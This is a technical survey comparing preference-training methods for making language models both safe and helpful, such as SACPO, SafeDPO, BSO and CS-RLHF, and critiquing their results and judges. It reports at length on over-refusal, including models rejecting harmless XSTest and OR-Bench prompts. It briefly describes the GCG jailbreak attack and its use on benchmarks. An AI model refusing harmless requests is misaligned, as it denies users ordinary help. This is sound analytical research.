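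The order of the stages mattered a great deal, and the goal trained last did better. The theorem predicts that order makes no difference if the penalties match. The 19-point gap in harmlessness is too large to be chance on AdvBench's 520 prompts, whereas the small differences in SACPO's own test of order could be. Order most likely mattered because each goal had its own prompts, so the second stage had no examples that would preserve the behavior learned in the first.

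### Do the prompts set a ceiling?

Huang and colleagues attribute the poor trade-off to the prompts. They scored the base model's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. On the safety prompts, more than 30% of answers scored 1, and sampling 64 answers instead of 16 did not improve the distribution of scores. On the ordinary prompts, the share of answers scoring 4 or 5 changed by less than two percentage points. They conclude that a prompt with a single purpose limits the scores its answers can reach, so more sampling can't help.

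These proportions are weak evidence for a ceiling. Drawing more answers from the same model should leave them about the same, however good an answer the prompt allows, and improve only the best answer. The instructions for scoring helpfulness also said to ignore safety and to give a 1 to any answer without useful information, so a bare refusal of a dangerous request gets the lowest score. The training results are stronger evidence, because pairs selected from 64 answers produced joint models no more helpful than pairs selected from 16.

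MORA rewrites the prompts so that one answer can be both safe and helpful. It starts with safety prompts on which the model's average helpfulness score is below 3.5 and pairs each with a random harmless request. Another language model then writes four versions of a single message combining the two. In one example, the user wants help getting a legally parked car towed and then asks about a technique in cognitive behavioral therapy.

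The model in training generates eight answers to each version. MORA discards any version whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. It keeps the remaining version with the widest reward gap between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one, and those two answers become the training pair.

A merged prompt might ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and how to gas a roommate with them. A good answer gives the safety advice and refuses the rest. The rejected answer in a MORA pair is always unsafe, so training never directly penalizes a refusal of the whole message. The model has to learn from the preferred answers alone that it should answer the harmless half.

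Huang and colleagues replaced the ordinary safety data with 5,856 of these examples. Joint training on them gave 96.54% harmless answers and a helpfulness win rate of 79.13%, compared with 56.15% and 71.05% for joint DPO on the original data. Staged training with MORA gave 99.26% harmless answers and a 73.23% win rate when safety came first, and 99.79% and 64.38% when helpfulness came first. They call the method robust to the order of training, although the order changed the helpfulness win rate by about 9 points.

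In another experiment, the researchers trained for helpfulness first, as SACPO usually does, and then trained on 10,000 ordinary safety examples plus up to 5,000 from MORA. As they added MORA examples, harmlessness stayed above 97% and the helpfulness win rate rose steadily, to as much as 73%.

A simpler explanation for this last result is that the merged prompts put harmless requests back into the safety stage, so the model keeps training on ordinary answers. Adding 5,000 ordinary helpfulness pairs to the safety stage instead of the merged prompts would test this, but Huang and colleagues did not report such a run. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, however, because in joint training every method already includes ordinary requests, and MORA was still 9 points more helpful and slightly more harmless than RSDPO-W, a method that selects pairs with a large reward gap.

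None of these experiments measured refusals of harmless questions that merely look dangerous. AdvBench rewards refusals, and AlpacaEval consists mostly of everyday requests.

### What the comparison says about SACPO

Huang and colleagues did not test SACPO, and their staged DPO may differ from it in ways that matter.

According to their appendix, the main experiments trained for safety first, the reverse of SACPO's usual order. If that includes the staged runs with win rates of 34% to 46%, those models finished with helpfulness training and still ended up less helpful than the SFT model. The same order gave a win rate of 72.29% with UltraFeedback, so the choice of training pairs probably caused much of the poor result, and the runs are not good evidence about staging in general.

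The appendix lists one learning rate and three passes through the data, but it gives no value of $\beta$ and mentions no separate tuning for each stage. In SACPO, the second-stage penalty controls the balance between helpfulness and safety, and Wachi and colleagues tried several values. If Huang and colleagues used the same penalty in both stages, they tested only $\lambda=1$.

They also don't say whether the second stage used the first-stage model as its reference. If it didn't, SACPO's theory predicts forgetting.

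The joint training also differs somewhat from the version in the theorem, which scores every answer for both helpfulness and safety. Mixing two datasets instead trains the model for helpfulness on some prompts and for safety on others.

The difference in data is less favorable to SACPO. In its main experiment, both stages used the same prompts and answers, so the model could not drift unnoticed on the helpfulness prompts during the safety stage. Being able to combine separate datasets is supposed to be one of SACPO's advantages, but a developer who does this is in a position more like that of Huang and colleagues. In SACPO's Llama 2 experiment, the two stages used separate data and the model lost only a little helpfulness, but both sets of data came from the same collection.

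A fair comparison would use the same pairs for both methods, update the reference model between stages and try several penalties for each method.

### Keeping the stages apart

Another remedy, suggested by the formula for a single update, is to make every update in the second stage perpendicular to the directions that matter for the first. This would remove the interference, at least to first order. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to do this in *OrthAlign*.

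Their first stage trains for harmlessness and produces a matrix of weight changes, $\Delta W$. A singular value decomposition splits that matrix into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much they contribute to the change. The top directions contain most of what the model learned about safety, so the helpfulness stage may use only directions near the bottom:

$$\Delta W_{\text{new}}=\hat U\hat U^{\top}\,\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$$

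The columns of $\hat U$ are the permitted directions, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss for the new goal. The equation omits the learning rate and the sign. OrthAlign decides how many directions to permit by enlarging the lowest-ranked ones and taking as many as it can while the reward on safety prompts shifts by no more than a set tolerance.

Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on how much such updates can change a safety score. Their proof defines the protected directions by the curvature of that score, but their method takes them from $\Delta W$, and the two sets may differ. The proof also requires the score to curve upward, but a model trained for safety should be near a maximum, where the score curves downward. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

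SPO (Sequential Preference Optimization) is a staged version of MODPO. Like SACPO, it uses the model from each stage as the reference model for the next. It was tested on two goals with the SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2 datasets.

| Method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Staged DPO | 71.24% | 60.24% |
| Staged DPO with projection | 93.84% | 65.71% |
| SPO | 71.15% | 61.24% |
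| SPO with projection | 92.88% | 67.28% |

As intended, the projection mainly protected harmlessness, the goal trained first. Helpfulness also rose by 5 or 6 points, which is harder to explain because the projection restricts helpfulness training. The restriction may reduce overfitting, or the unrestricted runs may have been badly tuned.

SPO scored about the same as staged DPO. SPO is the closest method here to SACPO, so this is some evidence that moving the reference model isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

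The staged DPO result also differs greatly from Huang and colleagues' result on the same two datasets, where harmlessness was at least 97.5% and helpfulness at most 46.39%. The two papers share several authors and report identical scores for their SFT models, so "staged DPO" evidently covers procedures that produce very different results.

Lin and colleagues also tested different fixed numbers of permitted directions, averaging five runs for each. Harmlessness fell from 93.80% to 81.34% as the number rose from 12 to 26, while helpfulness stayed between about 64% and 66% from 14 directions upward. Allowing more than 14 directions therefore weakened the harmlessness learned in the first stage without improving helpfulness, the aim of the second.

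With SACPO's usual order, the same technique would protect helpfulness during safety training. Lin and colleagues offer little evidence about how well that would work, because they trained for harmlessness first in their main experiments.

### Overfitting in the safety stage

A safety stage can also do damage if the model overfits the safety data. The model then changes more than it needs to and may still fail on unfamiliar attacks.

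In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models with DPO for safety. Mistral-7B's share of safe answers to direct harmful requests rose from 47.12% to 70.29%. Its share of safe answers under GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of text to the prompt, fell from 76.97% to 65.25%. Its score on HHH, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, fell from 94.57% to 88.69%. The GCG test started from only 25 prompts, and Vicuna-7B improved on it, so Mistral-7B's drop on that test may not be typical.

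Zhao and colleagues suspect that the trouble comes from pairs in which the model understands one answer much better than the other. They measure understanding by mutual information, meaning how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about its next words. When they split a dataset by the size of this difference, the pairs with large differences were easier to fit but produced slightly less safe models. This supports their explanation only weakly, since the gap for Mistral was 1.28 points on StrongReject and 4 points on XSTest, or eight of its 200 unsafe prompts.

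Their method, B-DPO, gives less weight to the better-understood answer. If $I_w$ and $I_l$ are the mutual information for the preferred and rejected answers, the weights on their log-probability changes are

$$a_w=\frac{2I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha}+I_l^{\alpha}},\qquad a_l=\frac{2I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha}+I_l^{\alpha}}$$

With the paper's setting of $\alpha=1.5$, if the preferred answer has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, their weights are 0.52 and 1.48 respectively. Another factor keeps the overall size of the update close to ordinary DPO's.

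On StrongReject, using B-DPO instead of DPO raised the share of safe answers from 84.03% to 92.01% for Qwen2-7B and from 70.29% to 73.48% for Mistral. Mistral's HHH score was 90.50%, so B-DPO recovered only part of that loss. Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so their results don't show whether B-DPO causes more over-refusal.

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace overfitting to a few pairs that dominate the updates. They trained Pythia-2.8B for three passes through a safety dataset, the same number SACPO used in each stage, and measured how much each pair contributed to the gradient. Gradually, a small share of the pairs came to supply most of the gradient, while accuracy on new comparisons stalled or fell.

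This could be a serious problem if those pairs are mislabelled. Labellers often disagree about safety, as the crowdworkers for Safe RLHF did.

CompassDPO limits the influence of such pairs in two ways. After the first 30% of training, it partly reverses the preference in a few pairs that the model strongly contradicts. It also reduces the largest 30% of losses in each batch toward a threshold.

On Llama-3-8B, one automatic judge rated 26.57% of answers unsafe after DPO and 4.51% after CompassDPO. An earlier method, Dr.DPO, reached 4.39%, so the result doesn't show that the improvement requires CompassDPO's particular mechanism. CompassDPO's advantage was clearer when Liu and colleagues reversed 30% of the preference labels. Pythia then gave unsafe answers 22.06% of the time with CompassDPO, 31.95% with Dr.DPO and 69.05% with DPO.

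These safety gains may worsen forgetting in a model already trained to be helpful. All the safety-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B refused many of OR-Bench's hard but harmless prompts, and the CompassDPO version refused more than the ordinary DPO version. When Liu and colleagues removed the high-loss pairs completely instead of reducing their influence, the model became slightly safer, but it refused even more harmless prompts and did worse on general tests.

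## How does SACPO compare with methods that train in one stage?

Several groups, including Peng and colleagues and Du and colleagues, have tested SACPO, and most of the newer tests compare it with methods that train for helpfulness and safety at the same time. SACPO usually did worse. But each group was promoting a rival method, and these methods differ from SACPO in their data, starting models and definition of safety, as well as in the number of stages.

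### SafeDPO

SACPO requires answers to be safe enough on average. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the stricter requirement that Dai and colleagues had relaxed, which is that the model must never give an unsafe answer. If every unsafe answer has a reward of minus infinity, the exact solution of KL-penalized training is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

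This is the ideal helpful model with the unsafe answers deleted and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In the cleaning-products example with three possible answers and $\beta=1$, it refuses 19.7% of the time, gives the safe advice 80.3% of the time, and never explains how to produce gas.

As $\lambda$ grows, SACPO's ideal model approaches the same percentages, so in this example SafeDPO is equivalent to SACPO with an unlimited penalty on harm. The two methods differ when labellers rate a refusal as safer than good advice. SACPO's safety stage then favors the refusal, whereas SafeDPO counts both answers as safe and ranks them by helpfulness.

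SafeDPO needs pairs with a label for the more helpful answer and a safe or unsafe label for each answer. It changes the pairs before training:

- If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap places, so the safe answer becomes the preferred one.
- If both answers are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

For example, labellers might judge the recipe for gas more helpful than the household advice. The swap turns that pair into training in favor of the household advice. The loss on each remaining pair is

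$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)-m\,\Delta\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the scaled change in an answer's log-probability, as in ordinary DPO. The number $m$ is 1 if the rejected answer is unsafe and 0 if both answers are safe. The margin $\Delta$ is the only new setting.

Kim and colleagues prove that training on the changed pairs has the same ideal solution as the strict problem, provided the reference model has at least some fixed chance of giving a safe answer to every prompt. They also prove that the margin doesn't change this solution. On a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows, so the ideal gap is infinite whatever the margin.

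A real model never reaches an infinite gap, so the margin can still matter a great deal. At the start of training, a margin of $\Delta=10$ roughly doubles the weight of a mixed pair, from 0.5 to almost 1. In ordinary DPO, that weight falls to 0.12 when the scaled gap reaches 2, but with the margin it stays close to 1 until the gap approaches 10. Kim and colleagues found that moderate margins worked well and that a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

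Dropping pairs also means that a prompt with two unsafe answers contributes nothing to training, even though such prompts are probably among the most dangerous in the dataset. In SACPO's safety stage, the model can still learn from these pairs which answer is less harmful.

### SafeDPO against the released SACPO models

Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, the dataset used for SACPO, and compared it with the publicly released SACPO and P-SACPO models. Using the released models removed the risk that they would train SACPO badly themselves.

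Every model answered about 800 test prompts. A reward model scored helpfulness on a scale where the SFT model gets 0 and a model trained with DPO for helpfulness alone gets 10. A cost model and GPT-4 separately judged whether each answer was safe. The last two columns show results on XSTest, judged by GPT-5.1, and count partial refusals as refusals.

| Model | Helpfulness score | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered safely |
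|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness only | 10.00 | 37.59% | 43.36% | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO for safety only | 0.52 | 75.69% | 83.83% | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 88.97% | 96.62% | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.80 | 89.60% | 96.12% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 3.88 | 85.46% | 94.11% | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.87% | 100.00% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

SafeDPO was the safest model by every measure, but it also refused harmless prompts most often. It refused 31 of the 250 in XSTest, compared with six for SACPO and three for P-SACPO. On the 200 unsafe prompts, SACPO gave 28 unsafe answers and SafeDPO gave none. Both differences are much too large to be due to chance.

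Wachi and colleagues did not test SACPO for this kind of over-refusal, but these results show that the released models have little of it. SACPO is more likely than SafeDPO to answer someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but it is also more likely to answer someone who wants to gas a roommate.

Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's refusals to its strict constraint, which may make the model cautious about harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The constraint alone can't explain the refusals, since the ideal solution never ranks a refusal above safe, helpful advice. More likely, training on other prompts changes the responses to these harmless ones through shared weights, and a large margin could make this effect worse. The XSTest results are for $\Delta=10$ only, so they don't show whether a smaller margin would reduce the refusals.

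The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training in one stage. SafeDPO started from a Llama 2 version of Alpaca-7B that had undergone further supervised fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, while SACPO started from the older Alpaca-7B of the Safe RLHF study. Each released SACPO model also has one fixed balance between helpfulness and safety, and a version with a larger $\lambda$ might have been as safe as SafeDPO.

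### What makes SafeDPO safe?

Kim and colleagues tested whether removing bad examples would be enough by training a model with ordinary DPO on only the pairs whose more helpful answer was safe. The cost model rated just 49.75% of the trained model's answers safe. SafeDPO uses the same pairs but adds the swapped pairs and the margin, so one or both of these additions must account for most of its safety.

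They argue that the swap matters more than the margin, because adding a margin to other versions of DPO brought only modest gains. Their own results suggest otherwise for one version, DPO trained for safety alone. Adding a margin of 10 raised its share of safe answers from 76.82% to 93.88% and its helpfulness score from 1.04 to 3.43. SafeDPO scored 97.24% and 4.86 in the same tests, so the margin closes most of the safety gap between the two methods.

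This matters for SACPO because its second stage is also DPO for safety. SACPO could use the same margin there and keep its separate stages, as long as the safety data include labels for safe and unsafe answers. The margin might also cause over-refusal, as in SafeDPO.

SafeDPO's single stage took about 23 minutes on a machine with 16 A100 GPUs, or roughly 6 GPU-hours. Safe RLHF took nearly 10 hours on the same equipment, including training its reward and cost models. SACPO's two stages took about 16 GPU-hours. The comparison with SACPO is rough because the software and settings differ, but neither method needs much compute for a model of this size. SafeDPO also reached similar levels of safety across models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, with 95.5% to 97.9% of answers rated safe.

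A bigger practical difference is the data each method needs. SafeDPO requires helpfulness and safety labels for the same answers, because it uses both to determine whether to swap a pair. SACPO can use separate datasets for the two goals as they are. To use SafeDPO, a developer with such datasets would have to add the missing labels to at least one of them.

### MoCAN and PeCAN

Huang, Li and colleagues' *One-Shot Safety Alignment* also trains in a single stage, by calculating $\lambda$ before training the language model. One version, MoCAN, scores answers with a reward model and a cost model. The other, PeCAN, uses two additional language models instead. Both create new preference labels from helpfulness plus $\lambda$ times safety, as C-DPO does, but they relabel and train only once.

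Kim and colleagues trained both versions with the public code and judged them with the reward and cost models they had used for SACPO. With $\lambda=3.2$, 90.63% of PeCAN's answers were safe, about the same share as SACPO's, but it scored only 0.61 for helpfulness, compared with SACPO's 2.80. With $\lambda=0.15$, its helpfulness rose to 5.35 and its share of safe answers fell to 48.38%. MoCAN scored about 6 for helpfulness, but at least half its answers were unsafe at every $\lambda$ they tried.

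These results favor SACPO over PeCAN, but they don't test the main advantage of either method. Kim and colleagues took their $\lambda$ values from the original study instead of choosing a safety threshold and calculating the $\lambda$ it required. MoCAN's largest $\lambda$ was 2, and a higher one might have made it much safer.

### BSO

BSO (Bregman Safety Optimization) is a family of one-stage losses that includes SafeDPO's. In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) start by subtracting a finite penalty $C$ from the helpfulness reward $r$ when an answer is unsafe. The ideal model then maximizes $r-Cs$ minus the usual KL penalty, where $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one.

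For any two answers, the ideal model satisfies

$$\underbrace{\frac{p(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)}{p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}}_{R_{\text{data}}}=\underbrace{\exp\!\Big(-\big[\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)+C(s_w-s_l)\big]\Big)}_{R_\theta}$$

The ratio on the left depends on how often people find each answer more helpful, and the ratio on the right depends on the model being trained and the safety labels. If the two sides match for every pair, the model is the ideal one, so training only has to make them match.

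BSO measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence. Take a convex function $h$, draw its tangent at $R_\theta$, and see how far $h$ lies above the tangent at $R_{\text{data}}$. The distance is zero only when the two ratios are equal. Nobody knows $R_{\text{data}}$ for an individual pair, but it can be removed from the calculation. Weighting the pairs by $R_{\text{data}}$ has the same effect as reversing their labels, and reversing a label turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$. Apart from a constant, the average divergence becomes

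$$\mathbb{E}\big[h'(R_\theta)\,R_\theta-h(R_\theta)-h'(1/R_\theta)\big]$$

which a developer can compute from ordinary preference pairs and safety labels. Different choices of $h$ give different losses with the same ideal solution.

One choice gives $\log(1+R_\theta)$, which is SafeDPO's loss with $C$ in place of $\Delta$. Nguyen and colleagues base their main criticism of SafeDPO on this result. They say Kim and colleagues added the margin as a heuristic, whereas BSO derives it from the penalty on unsafe answers.

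The derivation is sound for the original pairs. Suppose an unsafe answer is 0.5 points more helpful than a safe one, so people prefer it about 62% of the time, and $C=2.5$. The loss is then smallest when training moves the safe answer 2 points ahead, as the penalty requires.

But Nguyen and colleagues found that training with a large $C$ was unstable, so they swap and drop pairs by the same rules as SafeDPO and add a smaller $C$ as a margin. After the swap, the safe answer is always the preferred one. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the 2-point solution disappears. The swap acts like a very large penalty, but the derivation no longer justifies any particular size for the remaining margin, so the margin in the version of BSO they trained is about as heuristic as SafeDPO's.

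The real difference is how much weight each pair gets. With SafeDPO's loss, a pair's weight can never exceed 1. Nguyen and colleagues prefer a choice of $h$ that gives the weight

$$W(R_\theta)=\frac{R_\theta^{\,1+\kappa}+R_\theta^{-\kappa}}{4}$$

Here $\kappa$ controls how much extra weight goes to pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. When both answers are safe, the weight starts at 1/2, as in ordinary DPO.

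BSO's main experiments used $C=30$ and $\kappa=0.2$. If the code follows the published formula, a mixed pair starts with $R_\theta=e^{30}$ and a weight of about $10^{15}$. The experiments also capped the total size of each update, which would keep training from breaking down, but a single mixed pair would still overwhelm every other pair in its batch. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of $C$ as moderate, and it makes it unclear whether BSO's results come from the weighting its theory recommends or from the cap.

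### BSO against SACPO

Nguyen and colleagues tested BSO on two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, using PKU-SafeRLHF-30K as training data. They compared five methods on helpfulness and the share of safe answers. BSO had the best combination of the two on both models. SACPO, SafeDPO and Safe RLHF were all safer than the SFT model but less helpful. In a second test on the Llama model, with DeepSeek-V4 as the judge, BSO ranked first on both measures and SACPO ranked in the middle.

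Nguyen and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence about SACPO than the SafeDPO test, because they trained SACPO themselves and list settings for BSO but not for SACPO. The choice of settings could easily decide the result, as it may have when Peng and colleagues tested SACPO on Llama-3.2-3B.

By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues tuned BSO carefully. They tried eight values of $C$ and six of $\kappa$ on the Qwen model, apparently judging them on the same test prompts as the final comparison. Performance depended heavily on both settings. BSO was safest at $C=30$, where it was only slightly safer than SafeDPO, and its safety fell at 40 and above. When $\kappa$ reached 0.6, both helpfulness and safety dropped sharply. A developer who uses BSO to avoid tuning SACPO's $\lambda$ may therefore have to tune $C$ and $\kappa$ instead.

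### CS-RLHF's fixed penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* keeps reinforcement learning but removes the changing multiplier of Safe RLHF. Its method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

$$J_R-\lambda\,\max(J_C,\,0)$$

where $J_R$ is average reward and $J_C$ is the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit. The main runs used $\lambda=20$ throughout. Whenever a batch of answers is too harmful on average, training applies the full penalty. Once the average is below the limit, the penalty disappears and training concentrates on helpfulness. Because the limit still applies to the average, very cautious answers can offset harmful ones, as in SACPO and Safe RLHF.

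The "certifiable" part is a theorem that if no answer's reward is larger than $R_{\max}$, the ideal model's average cost exceeds the limit by at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$. With rewards of up to 5 and $\lambda=20$, the excess could reach 0.25, which is large for a cost between 0 and 1. The proof also assumes that the best model within the limit has an average reward of at least zero. Without this assumption, the possible excess doubles.

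A fixed penalty also needs tuning. With a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 30, all answers were safe according to the cost model, but many became much less helpful. The value of 20 came from trying several values, and a SACPO user has to find $\lambda$ the same way.

CS-RLHF also uses a new cost model, trained on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe instead of on comparisons. The examples include jailbreaks and harmless answers containing words such as "hacking", so the cost model should learn to judge an answer by its meaning rather than its vocabulary.

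### What people preferred

Human judges compared CS-RLHF with SACPO, P-SACPO and Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives these counts:

| Opponent | Quality judged | CS-RLHF preferred | Opponent preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACPO | Helpfulness | 695 | 461 | 16 |
| SACPO | Harmlessness | 554 | 509 | 109 |
| P-SACPO | Helpfulness | 432 | 258 | 482 |
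| P-SACPO | Harmlessness | 127 | 97 | 948 |
| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness | 602 | 503 | 67 |
| Safe RLHF | Harmlessness | 677 | 455 | 40 |

CS-RLHF was clearly more helpful than SACPO, with a lead of almost seven standard errors when ties are excluded. On harmlessness, it led by 45 prompts, which is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. The paper nevertheless describes CS-RLHF's advantage as statistically meaningful across the full comparison.

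Judges called 948 of the harmlessness comparisons with P-SACPO a tie, but only 109 of those with SACPO. The two models are closely related, so such a large difference suggests that the judges did not apply the same standard to both sets of comparisons.

CS-RLHF also had a data advantage, because the test prompts come from the same collection as its cost model's training examples, and SACPO had no comparable training on jailbreaks. A separate experiment on prompts from this collection indicates how much this could matter. People judged 64.0% of Safe RLHF's answers safe. This rose to 70.3% when only its penalty was replaced with the fixed one, 75.3% when only its cost model was replaced, and 93.6% when both were. Most of the gain therefore depended on the new cost model. A fairer test of the training methods would give SACPO the same safety data.

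These comparisons also give mixed evidence on whether SACPO improves on Safe RLHF. CS-RLHF's lead over SACPO was larger than its lead over Safe RLHF on helpfulness but smaller on harmlessness, which suggests that SACPO was less helpful than Safe RLHF but safer. In Kim and colleagues' test, the released SACPO model was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, and about equally safe. Wachi and colleagues had found SACPO both more helpful and safer.

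This disagreement may come partly from the prompts, since Wachi and colleagues measured helpfulness on ordinary requests, while the later tests included many harmful ones. Kim and colleagues also trained their own Safe RLHF model. Its helpfulness score averaged 3.25 over three runs, with a standard error of 0.54, so SACPO's lower score of 2.80 may only reflect variation between runs.

### What each method requires

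The results in these studies come from different prompts, judges and starting models, so a single ranking would be misleading. The practical requirements are easier to compare:

| Method | Preference-training stages for the language model | Labels | Extra models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACPO | Two | Helpfulness and safety judgements, possibly from separate datasets | None |
| P-SACPO | Two, followed by a merge | Same as SACPO | None |
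| SafeDPO | One | Helpfulness comparisons, with safe or unsafe labels for the same answers | None |
| BSO | One | Same as SafeDPO | None |
| MoCAN | One | Helpfulness and safety judgements | Reward model and cost model |
| PeCAN | One | Helpfulness and safety judgements | Two language models that supply the scores |
| CS-RLHF | One, with PPO | Helpfulness comparisons and separate safe or unsafe labels | Reward model and cost model |

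SafeDPO and BSO are simpler than SACPO only for a developer whose answers already have both kinds of label.

### Can the judges be trusted?

Most of these results depend on automated judges, which are least reliable on helpfulness. In Kim and colleagues' study, five people rated the answers that the SFT model, Safe RLHF and SafeDPO gave to 100 questions, but did not rate SACPO's. They called 86.8% of the SFT model's answers helpful, compared with 49.9% of SafeDPO's. GPT-4 instead gave SafeDPO the higher average helpfulness score, 8.14 compared with 4.25 for the SFT model, and the reward model also scored SafeDPO higher.

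The main cause is that the human raters and GPT-4 defined helpfulness differently. When a test question came from a user who wanted to abuse a pet without anyone noticing, the human raters were instructed to call an answer that explained how to do it helpful but harmful. GPT-4 tends to give such answers a low score for helpfulness. When a user asked for the best scams, it scored a detailed list of scams 1 or 2 out of 10, and scored a reply that advised against cheating people and suggested legal ways to make money between 8 and 10.

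Either definition is reasonable, but under GPT-4's, safety counts twice. A safer model scores higher on both harmlessness and helpfulness, so it can appear to have avoided the trade-off when it has only given up some helpfulness for safety. Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4 essentially the same instructions for judging helpfulness, so their second test has the same weakness.

Kim and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing helpfulness only where both answers were safe. GPT-5.1 still preferred SafeDPO to SACPO 73.90% of the time and to P-SACPO 68.22% of the time. This is better evidence that SafeDPO's answers were more useful, but people might not agree with GPT-5.1. In the same kind of comparison, it preferred SafeDPO to Safe RLHF 59.66% of the time, but the human raters found the two almost equally helpful, at 49.9% and 49.7%. The human test was small and used yes-or-no labels,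 so it could have missed a modest difference.

The wording of the instructions can also change the result. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare Safe RLHF with the SFT model using two sets of instructions from earlier studies. Safe RLHF won on helpfulness 85.51% of the time with one set and 67.50% with the other.

Reward and cost models have a different problem, because a method can learn to score well on the model used to evaluate it. Kim and colleagues scored the same methods with an older reward model, nearly identical to the one used to train Safe RLHF. On a scale from 0 to 10, Safe RLHF got 10 and SafeDPO got 1.3, but with the newer reward model SafeDPO was slightly ahead. SACPO never trains against a reward model, so this kind of evaluation puts it at a disadvantage against any method that does.

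Reported accuracy differs widely even for a single cost model. Dai and colleagues reported that their first cost model classified 95.62% of answers correctly. On 1,000 answers from the same family of data, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* found that the Safe RLHF cost model labelled 422 of 466 safe answers unsafe, for an overall accuracy of 57.8%. The gap is so large that the two groups probably used different versions of the model or different cut-offs for calling an answer unsafe.

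Automated judges do better when they judge only whether an answer is safe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compared human verdicts with those of WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group, on 200 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test. For four models, the human and WildGuard figures for the share of safe answers differed by at most 4 percentage points and ranked the models in the same order. But judges that agree on plainly harmful requests may still disagree on borderline answers. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-4 rated 96.12% of SACPO's answers safe, while the cost model rated 89.60% of the same answers safe.

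## Can safety training leave reasoning accuracy intact?

Several groups report methods that make a model much safer while lowering its accuracy by only a point or two. The methods are based on different explanations of why safety training reduces accuracy: that safety examples are in a style foreign to the model, that safety updates disturb weights the model needs for other tasks, or that the model copies fixed answers instead of correcting its own. More than one of these may be true, and each method tests the explanation it is based on.

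As the earlier measurements showed, accuracy after safety tuning means little without scores for safety and over-refusal.

### Safety examples in an unfamiliar style

Most safety datasets contain answers written by people or by models other than the one being trained. Xie and colleagues suspected that this mismatch causes the loss of reasoning accuracy. In their method, DGR (distribution-grounded refinement), the target model first rewrites each safety example, restating the reasoning in its own words and then separately restating the final answer. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, a filter rejects it and the original text stays in the dataset. The model then undergoes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on this dataset.

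DGR was tested on s1.1-7B. Before safety tuning, the model averaged 57.8% accuracy and gave safe answers 38.3% of the time. R1-ACT is a set of 959 examples whose reasoning explicitly assesses whether a request is harmful.

| Safety data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, rewritten data | Safe answers, original data | Safe answers, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
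| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Xie and colleagues report accuracy gains of 30.2% on DirectRefusal and 21.2% on R1-ACT. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases are about 163% and 100%.

Safety was nearly equal within each pair, so DGR did not raise accuracy by leaving the model much more harmful. The main exception was WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, where the DirectRefusal model's share of safe answers fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. The pattern was the same for the larger s1.1-32B, whose accuracy rose with DGR from 47.0% to 60.1%, compared with 68.4% before safety tuning, while its share of safe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 91.6% to 82.0%.

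Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that s1.1-7B lost with DirectRefusal, but only a fifth of what it lost with STAR-1. All three 7B models remained 9 to 16 points below their starting accuracy. Either an unfamiliar style is only part of the problem, or the rewrites still differ from what the model would write unprompted.

Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the model's writing drifted from its original style. They compared its answers to MATH500 before and after tuning on DirectRefusal, measuring how similar they were in wording and meaning. As the number of original safety examples grew to 600, both similarity and accuracy fell, with accuracy going from 56.6% to 16.4%. In a second series of runs, each with 600 examples, increasing the rewritten share from none to all raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both series seem to include the same setup, 600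 examples with none rewritten, but their accuracies for it differ by almost 13 points, so single runs are evidently noisy.

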